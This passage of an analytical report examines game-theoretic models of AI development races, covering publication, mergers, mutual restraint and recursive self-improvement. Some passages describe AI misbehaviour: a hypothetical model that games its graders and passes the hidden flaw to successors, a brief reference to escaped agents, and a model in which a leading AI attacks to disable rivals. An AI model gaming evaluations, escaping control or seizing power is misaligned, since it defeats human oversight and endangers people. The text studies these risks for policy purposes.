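If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all labs would work from the same knowledge and arrive together, so none could get a head start. A lab that did less research would delay its rivals exactly as much as itself. If it cut its research enough to delay everyone by a month, it would remove the full V and lose only r, as under a common rule. In Gan's model, publication therefore removes both causes of the race, and the average research share falls to 0.06 percent without any limit on speed.

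This is compatible with the finding that a race can become more dangerous when rivals know one another's capabilities. In that case, a rival learns how far ahead the leader is but not how to catch up. Here, the rival gets the findings themselves, which eliminates the lead.

Real releases fall short of the ideal in three ways. They often come late, which leaves the publisher with a head start. At Gan's value of κ, a four-month delay would multiply the publisher's odds against a rival by about 1.35. Labs also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to race again. Foreign rivals can also read what domestic labs publish, which the model omits.

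Publication would need enforcing too, because a lab that secretly withheld an important finding would gain most when all the others were open. The model also covers only the danger of misaligned AI. If the findings helped terrorists or criminals build dangerous systems, publication could slow the labs and still make the world less safe. The result is most useful for explaining why labs race, since it shows that the incentive depends on being able to keep a lead. As a policy, publication would require nearly complete disclosure by companies whose value depends largely on their secrets.

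### Why more labs need not mean faster labs

Gan's main results oddly assume that the industry's total hazard at a given speed does not depend on the number of labs. Adding a fourth lab therefore makes the first three labs' systems less dangerous, because each lab now contributes a quarter of the total instead of a third. Gan uses this assumption to isolate how the number of labs affects incentives. If each lab can lose control of its own AI, it is more natural to give every lab a fixed hazard and let the total grow with the number of labs.

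On that alternative assumption, the hazard that a month of delay must remove becomes

3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π,

where the 3s stay fixed because each lab always contributes as much as one of the original three. With the same prize, this comes to about 7.5 percent for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Past three labs, each one may slow down a little, since the prize is a shrinking share of what they all stand to gain. Total risk still rises with every lab added, at least up to five, because there are more places where something can go wrong. So on either assumption more labs mean more danger, but a crowded industry is not necessarily one in which everybody races harder.

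A rival can also make a firm more patient. In the model of Choi and colleagues, a firm that waits can test its own system while it watches what happens to its rival's. Suppose that the two systems are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe, that tests catch 80 percent of unsafe systems, and that an unsafe system costs its maker as much as a safe one earns in a period. A firm that releases early keeps 60 percent of the market if the other follows. If the chance that the systems are unsafe is 56 percent, the expected payoffs, in units of one period's monopoly profit, are:

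| | Rival releases early | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm releases early** | 0.160 | 0.144 |
| **Firm waits** | 0.176 | 0.119 |

Each firm does better by doing the opposite of its rival, so one releases early and the other waits to see what happens. If the chance of an unsafe system rises to 59 percent, each would like the other to release first, so neither releases early, even though they would earn more in total if one of them did.

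A larger advantage for the first mover reverses this. If the early firm keeps 90 percent of the market and the chance of an unsafe system is 62 percent, both firms release immediately, although both would earn more if both waited. Choi and colleagues find that, as the danger grows, firms typically release too early at first, then wait too long, until the risk is high enough that waiting is also best for their joint profits. Similarity between the systems can worsen either mistake. A rival's experience becomes more informative, which encourages waiting, but it is also more likely that both systems turn out safe and the firms have to share the market, which makes being first more valuable.

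A merged firm would avoid both mistakes, because it would have no rival to beat to market and would benefit from everything it learned. But it could still release too early from society's point of view if the share of the harm it pays for in damages is smaller than the share of the benefits it earns as profit.

Competition among an AI company's customers may be good for safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), firms that build products on a model bear some of the costs when it is unsafe, so they pay more for access to a safer one. Competition among these firms generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. But the analysis leaves out catastrophic risks, which would largely harm people who never bought the model. The result is a reason to want many companies to use advanced AI, though one could still want few companies to develop it.

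### Whether to merge the Western projects

If fewer labs are safer, merging them is an obvious proposal. If all the labs merged into one, Gan's condition for delay would become V ≥ r, the same as under a common rule. But merging only the Western projects would leave them racing China's. If one Chinese lab were as strong as each of three American ones, merging the American labs would reduce the number of racing labs from four to two, and the risk in the main version of Gan's model would fall from 81 to 53 percent. The model probably overstates this benefit, because it gives each lab the same computing power regardless of how many labs there are, whereas the merged lab would have the computing power of all three and could go faster.

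Forethought doubts that a merger would reduce racing much, even within the West. Teams inside one project could still compete with each other, and the government could use regulation to restrain separate projects. Some competition also improves safety. Rivals examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference. It is unclear whether these benefits outweigh the pressure to hurry.

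Merging American AI projects might increase the United States' lead over China by pooling computing power, which would give it more time to pause when its AI was about to become dangerous. But a large project might be slower and less inventive, and China might respond with a merger of its own or try to hold the United States back, for example by blockading Taiwan. Even with a large lead, the government would find it hard to pause if it had justified the merger by the need to beat China.

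A single project would have no Western competitor to check it, and it would probably work more closely with the US government because it wouldn't have to share the president's attention with other companies. The government could offset some of this with rules, such as one letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them, but a very powerful project might stop obeying such a rule.

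A merger would leave fewer separate information systems to protect from theft and more money to protect them. But a very large project might have so many staff and buildings that it gave thieves more ways in than the separate companies had. China has the skill and motive to keep attacking such a tempting target, so a merger would probably do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China. The government could get some of the same protection without a merger by requiring strong security at every company.

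Forethought tentatively thinks a merger would do more harm than good, partly because it believes regulating the race among Western companies is fairly feasible. That was a reasonable guess in December 2024, but two years later the companies' main joint commitment is voluntary and does not limit their speed. If binding rules remain out of reach, the case for a merger becomes stronger. The main drawback would still be that a merged project could be powerful enough to ignore the rules meant to restrain it.

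## When fear of a shared disaster makes rivals slow down

In most of the models so far, each developer chooses its speed or safety only once. Real developers watch one another and adjust their choices. A company that slows down may lead its rival to slow down too, and one that speeds up may start a race it didn't want. If the race endangers everyone in it, self-interested companies might therefore hold back without any law or treaty.

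### Two firms that can change speed at any time

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and of the institutions that have to cope with AI, rises at a steady rate g, slower than full speed. No disaster can happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face the hazard of a disaster that permanently ends their profits, and this hazard depends only on the leader's position.

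A unit of progress raises the logarithm of a firm's own profit by α and lowers its rival's by β, where α is larger than β. Firms discount future profits at rate r. When weighing a disaster, they count only their own lost profits, so any concern for other people would make restraint easier than it is in the model.

For illustration, let α be 0.5, β 0.3, r 0.3 and g 0.5, with time in years. A year at full speed then raises a firm's profit by 65 percent and cuts its rival's by 26 percent. Suppose the hazard is a constant λ anywhere above the threshold, and the firms start level with each other and exactly on it. If both race forever, their profits grow at a rate of α − β until disaster strikes. If both pace, keeping to the threshold at speed g, profits grow more slowly but there is no danger. In years of current profit, the two courses are worth

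racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(0.1 + λ)

pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 5.

So both firms prefer joint pacing once λ exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.1.

Fudenberg and Koh then ask which behaviour is an equilibrium. Their racing strategy is full speed whatever happens. Under their pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up, the leader chooses when to wait for it, and once they are level on the threshold both keep to it. There are two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, here 0.1 and 0.25:

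| Hazard per year | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 5 | Racing only |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 5 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 5 | Pacing only |

Below the lower cutoff, no promise to pace can last. Whatever its rival does, a firm that races forever does at least as well as it would if both firms raced, because a slower rival only makes racing more profitable.

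Nobody has measured these quantities for real companies, so the useful result is the order of the three regions. If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective" hazard, meaning the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value.

### Why preferring restraint is not enough

At a hazard of 0.2, each firm would get 50 percent more if both paced than if both raced, yet racing is still an equilibrium. If both go at half speed for a year, each loses about 10 percent of its later profits, and they avoid an 18 percent chance of disaster. A firm that slows down alone loses 22 percent because its rival keeps taking its customers. If the two start level, it doesn't avoid the danger either, because the rival still crosses the threshold. A firm that stayed at the threshold forever while its rival raced would get 1.8 years of profit,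 compared with 3.3 if it raced too.

A firm that is ahead can do more by waiting, because nobody crosses the threshold while its rival catches up. But giving up 22 percent of later profits to avoid an 18 percent chance of losing everything is not worthwhile. At a hazard of 0.3, a year of waiting avoids a 26 percent chance of disaster and becomes worthwhile. The leader's loss and gain balance at the upper cutoff, (1 − g)α. Above it, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because an equilibrium strategy has to be the best choice in every situation, including when a firm has pulled ahead.

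Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. One way to sustain restraint is for both firms to pace until either one races, and then for both to race forever. The threat is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. Fudenberg and Koh show that, if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this arrangement can hold permanently if and only if joint pacing is always worth at least as much as joint racing.

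Restraint also has to start early enough, because systems already above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. At a hazard of 0.2, two evenly matched firms will pause only if safety would catch up in less than about 1.6 years. If it would take longer, they gain more by continuing to race and accepting the risk. At a hazard of 0.3, they would wait up to 2.3 years.

When safety progress is faster, firms that keep to the threshold can grow faster, so they give up less by holding back. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the cutoffs would fall to 0.06 and 0.15, and a hazard of 0.2 would be enough to rule out racing. But g is set outside the model, so the model cannot show whether competing firms would fund that safety research themselves.

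### Progress that rivals cannot see

The firms in this version see each other's capabilities immediately. Real companies keep their strongest models private, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between building a model and deploying it. Rivals learn of the model only when it is deployed, which is also when it starts to earn money and pose a danger.

A firm that secretly races while its rival paces builds a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival can react. The rival may then race too, but at the same top speed it never catches up, so the cheat enjoys higher profits until disaster strikes. Between the two cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. With the same numbers as before, the longest lag it can survive is:

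| Hazard per year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.11 | 4 months |
| 0.12 | 8 months |
| 0.15 | 1.8 years |
| 0.2 | 4.6 years |

Secrecy therefore does the most damage where firms only slightly prefer restraint. At or above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. But with any lag, joint racing is also a Nash equilibrium at every hazard level.

These figures may be off in either direction. Cheating is riskier if a secret model can cause an accident before its release, as OpenAI's escaped agents did, but it is also more rewarding if the model speeds up its owner's research. Either way, a firm could benefit from letting outsiders see its internal progress, for example through embedded evaluators, because its rival would then have less reason to suspect it of cheating.

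Openness is more likely to help if companies can still change their plans after they see what others are doing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can respond when its rival speeds up, and the prospect of that response deters cheating. Openness is more likely to hurt just before a final, irreversible decision. The earlier model found that a race can be more dangerous when rivals know one another's capabilities because its teams choose only once, so a team that learns its rival is close behind can only cut its own precautions.

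### When a shared loss deters nobody

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion about fear. Two players can each deploy AGI at a cost I. With probability p it works safely and the first to deploy wins a prize V. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each of them C. If the winner takes everything, a player's expected payoffs are

deploying first: pV − (1 − p)C − I

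letting the rival deploy: −(1 − p)C.

The catastrophe costs the same in both lines, so each player deploys as soon as pV exceeds I, however large C is.

Suppose p is 0.8, I is 1, V is 5 and C is 20. Deploying first is worth −1 and letting the rival deploy is worth −4, so both rush to deploy, although each would get 0 if neither did. A player with no rival would deploy only if the prize exceeded 6.25, or 51.25 if C were 200. A player with a rival would deploy for any prize above 1.25 in either case. The paper calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens this region but doesn't make the rivals more careful.

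The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. The paper treats the rival's acceleration as "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". If waiting would lead the rival to wait too, a player would hold back, because deploying would yield −1 and waiting 0, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that refrains from attacking can expect to survive. With the same numbers, a first strike would be worthwhile only for a prize above 6.25, and this threshold would rise with the cost of war.

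Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that choose at the same time whether to accelerate. They make the more hopeful assumption that neither country takes the other's acceleration for granted. Cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived harm from accelerating exceeds the advantage of being first, although both countries may still accelerate.

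In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is level with a rival certain to race faces the same danger whatever it does, much like a player in the suicide region. But a firm that is ahead can postpone the danger, because its rival needs time to catch up. The suicide-region argument is therefore most convincing near the end of a race, when both sides could deploy within days, and much weaker years earlier, when each side has time to notice and respond to the other's actions.

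In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the effect of monitoring similarly depends on what it reveals. The leader could take its time if reliable checks showed that its rival was far from deployment. But a laggard that learned its rival was about to finish might rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything.

The paper proposes two ways to make the size of the catastrophe matter. One is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize, and with C at 20, about 44 percent would be enough. Or a regulator could require each developer to deposit twice C, or 40, and keep the deposit of anyone who deployed without an independent safety certificate. As the paper acknowledges, no company or state could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, so deposits are better suited to disasters that people would survive.

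### Races in which waiting makes a technology safer

Players in the suicide region compare their options at a single moment, so they learn nothing by waiting. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can learn by waiting. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about a new technology, and has some chance of moving up a level in each period. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology works and is perfectly safe. A disaster is worse for both states than losing.

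How dangerous the race becomes depends on the state that is behind. If that state doesn't much mind losing, or its technology has little chance of success, it waits. Catching up then makes the race more dangerous, because the state now has something worth deploying. But if it badly wants to avoid losing and has a fair chance of winning with what it has, it deploys a system it barely understands. Stafford and colleagues compare such a state to a runner who would lose honestly but is close enough to win by cutting a corner. In this case, catching up would make the race safer, since the state could get the same performance from a version it understood better.

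This is why a bigger lead can make the race more dangerous, contrary to the earlier finding. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cannot wait and learn, so a laggard that gambles is not passing up a safer option. Given Stafford and colleagues' result, other countries might be tempted to help a desperate laggard catch up, or to help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard quits. Stafford and colleagues caution that reducing hostility, which never increases the danger in their model, may work better.

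Making the technology safer, however, can increase the overall risk of disaster. In one example, hostility is fairly low and one state is ahead. If each use of a state's most powerful version carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster, both states hold off as long as they are unequal. Between 17 and 20 percent, only the laggard waits. Below 17 percent, both deploy their most powerful versions at every stage. Cutting the risk per use from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. The calculation assumes that the states always settle on the safest equilibrium available to them, so panic or poor coordination does not explain the result.

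In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes restraint more attractive because it raises the level of capability that firms can reach without any danger. In Stafford and colleagues' example, a safety improvement makes a reckless gamble less dangerous but still not safe, so more states take it. Whether safety research calms a race may therefore depend on which of these effects it has.

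### What rivals have to believe

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said an agreement to slow down would be very hard to enforce. Their answers suggest that at least two leading developers would rather not race, though neither committed to anything.

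Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, examine how much such rivals need to trust each other. Two firms develop at full speed until they stop for good. Each fears that the other may be a type that never stops, and each learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. In their numerical example the hazard is 1 per year, so firms that keep racing last one year on average. Suppose each firm sees only an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational and would ever stop. The average delay then has a strange effect:

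- If it is longer than about 2.3 years, both firms can stop immediately, although racing forever is also an equilibrium.
- If it is between about seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- If it is shorter than about seven months, a firm can afford to stop first, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow.

In the middle range, each firm learns what the other is doing quickly enough that it would rather keep going until it hears that the other has stopped. If both wait, neither stops. So better monitoring can make things worse before it makes them better, at least among rivals who deeply distrust each other.

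A chance as low as 8 percent is enough only because racing is so deadly in this example. With an average delay of two years, no equilibrium avoids disaster unless firms see at least a 9 percent chance that their rival is rational. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, that minimum would rise to about 38 percent. Avoiding disaster therefore takes much more trust when a race is moderately dangerous than when it is extremely dangerous.

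Rivals also have to believe that stopping would make them safer. *Racing to Ruin* briefly considers a danger that remains after everyone has stopped, perhaps because systems already in use could fail at any time. The incentive to stop then depends on how much danger further progress would add. A firm that thinks the risk is already severe but will not get worse has no reason to stop. A severe existing risk may even make a firm care less about small additional risks, since it has less of a future to protect.

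Disagreement about the size of the danger can start a race that most participants do not want. In the earlier example of two firms, where the cutoffs were 0.1 and 0.25, suppose one firm thinks the hazard is 0.05 and the other thinks it is 0.2. The optimist expects 6.7 years of profit from racing and 5 from pacing, so it races whatever its rival does. The pessimist would pace if its rival did too, but against the optimist it expects 1.8 years of profit from pacing and 3.3 from racing, so it also races. Roussel and colleagues find a similar case among states, in which one would pause but the other still prefers to race. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one is an optimist.

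Developers can agree that the danger is real and still not want to pause. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* calculates how likely a disaster must be before a developer would rather pause alongside a rival that pauses. The threshold is 10 percent if a disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent or more. Hassabis and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have said only that it is not zero. A leader who put the probability at 5 percent and thought a disaster 9 times as bad as winning was good would still choose to build, and could sincerely sign a statement that the risk of extinction deserves global attention.

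Abraham and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that both countries have the same view of the risks and benefits, and they conclude that coordination has to rest on common knowledge of the risks. Such common knowledge would be hard to achieve during a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even people trying to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe, and that racing encourages secrecy, which makes the risks harder to debate in public.

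Developers may also disagree about whose AI is safer. In the suicide-region example with a catastrophic loss of 20, a player might think its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. It would then expect deploying first to lower the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth 2. Deployment reduces its payoff by only 1, so it would go first even if the prize were worth nothing. Its rival may also think its own AI is the safer one, though they cannot both be right. If the loss were 200, the expected benefit of going first would rise to 20, so the players most afraid of a catastrophe would hurry the most.

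A limited AI disaster, which some people hope would frighten everyone into cooperating, could instead give rivals a stronger reason to finish first. If each developer is sure that its own system is the safest, learning that the stakes are higher makes winning seem more important. The disaster would slow these developers down only if it also shook their confidence in their own systems or persuaded governments to change what the winner and loser receive.

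## How AI that improves AI changes the race

In the race models so far, a lab's speed depends on its talent, its computing power and the precautions it skips. Once AI does much of the research, speed also depends on how good the lab's latest AI is, so being ahead may help a lab get further ahead. If that effect is strong, a race among near-equals could end with one winner.

### The feedback loop

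Recursive self-improvement starts with a model that can do useful research. The model writes code, runs experiments and analyses the results, and the lab uses the findings to train a better model. The new model does the same work faster, so the lab can train its successor sooner. People still direct this process. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude can carry out a well-specified experiment at least as well as a skilled person, but is much worse at choosing goals.

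Faster research does not guarantee runaway progress, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose that every generation of models is twice as capable as the one before and does research twice as fast, and that the first generation takes six months to build. The rest depends on how much more work each doubling takes:

| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Months per generation | Growth |
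|---|---|---|
| Three times as much | 6, 9, 13.5, ... | Slower than exponential |
| Twice as much | 6, 6, 6, ... | Exponential |
| The same | 6, 3, 1.5, ... | Faster than exponential |

In the last row, the endless series of doublings would fit into twelve months. No real process could do that, because chips, electricity or the time that experiments take would stop it at some point, whether after a few doublings or many.

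In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that skill at AI research, a narrow field, would produce AI that is good at everything. Computers can automatically check many results in AI research, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, so AI can become good at this work while it is still bad at editing video. The methods it discovers would then help in other fields. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it also worked for images. Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, thinks that defining a measure that models can't game is most of the job, and that this part is hard to automate.

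### The temptation to skip the examination

Testing a model before its public release delays sales, but testing it before the lab's own researchers may use it also delays every later model. This delay grows relative to the development cycle as research speeds up. A month of tests adds a sixth to a six-month cycle but doubles a one-month cycle. Customers would not notice if a lab skipped these tests, since they never see the model at that stage. A waiting period that bound every rival would remove the advantage of skipping them.

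A hidden flaw may spread from one model to its successors. Suppose a model has learned to make its work look good to whoever grades it, and the lab uses it to write training exercises, grade the answers and review code. Its successor learns from those grades, so it may pick up the same habit and be better at concealing it. If the lab then uses the old model to help examine the new one, the examiner has the flaw it is supposed to find. Engineers who discovered the problem five generations later might have to return to the last sound model and discard everything built since.

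By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and another copy of Claude reviewed every proposed change. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on the bugs behind past incidents on its website, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of them. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up with the code Claude produces. A hurried lab would then have a reason to drop human review. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) acknowledges that the company does not yet know how to get safely to full self-improvement with aligned models.

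Restricting one model may also do little to slow a lab down. In August 2026, OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities and limited it to more secure research environments. Over the following week, Astra-class models used 59 percent less computing power in the training work OpenAI analysed. But researchers shifted computing power to other models, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop.

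### When a small lead grows

If two labs' capabilities grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them never changes. A lab that starts out 1.25 times as capable as its rival is still 1.25 times as capable years later, when both are far stronger.

Under faster-than-exponential growth, the ratio increases. Let a lab's capability at month t be

1/(T − t),

where T is the month in which the formula reaches infinity. This is the last row of the earlier table, in which every doubling takes half as long as the one before. Give the leader a T of 12 and the follower a T of 15. The leader starts out growing at 8.3 percent a month and the follower at 6.7 percent, and the difference widens. With the follower's starting capability set to 1, the race goes like this:

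| Month | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 11 | 15 | 3.75 | 4 |
| 11.9 | 150 | 4.8 | 31 |

The follower always reaches each level of capability exactly three months after the leader, but the leader makes far more progress in three months near the end. If some physical limit stopped both labs at a capability of 150, the leader would get there at month 11.9 and the follower at month 14.9, and they would be equal again. So a runaway gives the leader overwhelming superiority for no longer than its original lead. The leader becomes a singleton only if it can use that time to stop the others.

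When progress is slower than exponential, leads shrink by themselves. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, a lead of 25 percent falls below 2 percent by the time the follower has become a hundred times as capable.

### What narrows a lead

The example assumes that each lab improves independently and that only ideas limit its speed. Real labs need computing power for experiments, and OpenAI expects this to matter more as AI removes other bottlenecks. The largest training runs also take three to four months, according to outside estimates cited by gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*. A lab with a three-month lead may therefore be only one big run ahead, unless it finds improvements that do not require a new one. Computing power can also preserve a lead, because a poorer rival with an equally good model could not use it as much. OpenAI's heaviest users ran up to $23,000 worth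 of coding agents a day, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

Followers can also copy the leader's techniques. Progress at the frontier roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that only OpenAI's models sped up at first. Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, and Anthropic then took the lead. If both labs sped up for the same reason, as nostalgebraist suspects, a decisive technique gave its inventor roughly a year's advantage.

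Researchers who change employers take their knowledge with them, and thieves can steal the model. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, considers the leading labs' security too weak to prevent such theft. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he warned that if a lab built a very powerful AI and held it back for safety reasons, the model or the techniques behind it might well leak. Slowing down during a takeoff would therefore be risky, because a thief could continue from the same point.

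All of these ways of catching up take time, however. Followers kept the race close in 2025 by copying techniques within a year, but that would be too slow if the leader went from human-level research to superintelligence in six months. Secrecy lengthens the delay, because rivals can't study a lab's best models if it stops releasing them.

### One winner or several

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model what happens while one AI is ahead. The first AI to become capable enough attacks as soon as it can, hoping to disable its rival permanently, and the second prepares a defence as soon as it can. The first wins outright if

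attack time < lag + defence time.

With a lag of 90 days and an attack that takes 60 days to prepare, the follower loses however quickly it could prepare a defence. If the attack takes 120 days and the defence takes 20, the follower is ready on day 110 and both survive. The time an AI needs to become capable of attack or defence does not matter in this model, because it is the same for both.

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work with probabilities. In one example, someone is fairly confident that rivals will lag the leader by months, that attacks and defences will take days, and that defending will be about twice as fast as attacking. That person should put the chance of a single winner at 92 percent or more, because a quick defence doesn't help a rival that arrives months too late.

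The answer changes if the lag is short. Suppose the lag averages 15 days, an attack takes 30 days on average and a defence takes 10, each with a standard deviation of 3 days. If the three vary independently and follow normal distributions, the chance of a single winner is about 17 percent. If the defence averages 20 days, the chance rises to 83 percent. So in a close race, 10 extra days to build a defence could decide whether power stays divided.

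The basic model has only two AIs, and the first always attacks. It also treats attack and defence times as fixed, but in a runaway the leader would plan its attack with a far more capable system than the follower would have for its defence. This would make a single winner even more likely than the formula implies.

People who expect several powers to persist think the leader wouldn't have time to improve far beyond its rivals and turn that superiority into control before they caught up. If each generation takes months to train, a lead of a few months allows only one or two rounds of improvement. Winning elections or buying up the world's chips would take longer than that. Hacking rivals to sabotage their training runs might be quick enough, but the rivals would have nearly as good an AI guarding them. Security that keeps a misaligned AI out of a lab's computers would also help keep out a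 rival's obedient one.

The others could also combine against the leader. If strength simply adds up, a leader that is 4 times as capable as each of its rivals can beat any one of them but not five together. Once it is 31 times as capable, it would take 32 of them to beat it, and at most about a dozen companies are near the frontier. In the example with T of 12 and 15, the leader's advantage grows from 4 times to 31 times in less than a month. A coalition would therefore have to form before the leader looked dangerous, and its members would have to know how strong the leader's secret models were. If growth is only exponential, they have years to notice the leader's growing advantage.

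Several powers are therefore likely to survive unless progress stays faster than exponential long enough for the leader to outpace rivals that copy it or ally against it. Even then, the leader would need a quick way to disable its rivals. These conditions are hard to meet, but a lab would need to meet them only once to end the competition.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a multipolar outcome. They suppose that each superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. A single winner would then have a 90 percent chance of not sharing them, while in a large population about a tenth of the AIs would. This comparison assumes that each AI's chance is independent of how the others turn out. If labs copied one another's methods, or trained their models on data from the same flawed predecessor, the whole population might share one defect. It also matters whether evenly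 matched AIs would avoid war, since people could be casualties even if some of the AIs were on their side.

### What the measurements of 2026 show

In November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often its agents finish researchers' tasks without human help, in a second report called *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

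| Time the task would take a person | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

Agents do a growing share of the work, and by August they were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday in OpenAI's research organisation. But high-level planning was a tiny fraction of their output. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these numbers, because the tasks that agents cannot do take up more and more of researchers' time. Runaway self-improvement requires even the slowest parts of the research process to speed up.

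Anthropic reports larger gains from its own use of Claude. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2024. On a standard test of speeding up the code that trains a small model, Claude's average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In another project, two researchers spent a week on a problem in AI safety and closed 23 percent of the gap between the starting point and the best possible result. A team of Claude agents closed 97 percent, though people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

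The only measure of judgement is weaker. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and asked Claude for a better next step. Its best model beat the human choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. The sample includes only moments when the human choice could be improved on, so these results do not mean Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. But the rise matters because a model that could also choose the direction of research would remove the main remaining bottleneck.

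Anthropic itself thinks that producing 8 times as much code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If coding took up half of a researcher's time and became 8 times as fast, the whole job would go only about 1.8 times as fast. In a July note, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, guesses that individual researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for research as a whole to go twice as fast.

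METR then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far. It concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main benchmark index gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. They were confident, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), that faster growth in training compute did not explain it,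 and they saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information that could speed up other developers, so it evidently believes rivals could copy what it has learned. Its public statements were also more reassuring than its private ones. In August it told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR (2026), in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*,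 agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Even a true doubling would not show which row of the earlier table applies. When AI first becomes useful for research, work speeds up once, even if every later improvement is much harder to find. Only a pace that kept rising would show a runaway. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic's speedup came from the same training methods as OpenAI's in 2024, that speedup may also have little to do with AI doing research, since agents were not good enough for that in 2024. Epoch AI likewise found that three of four measures of capability accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

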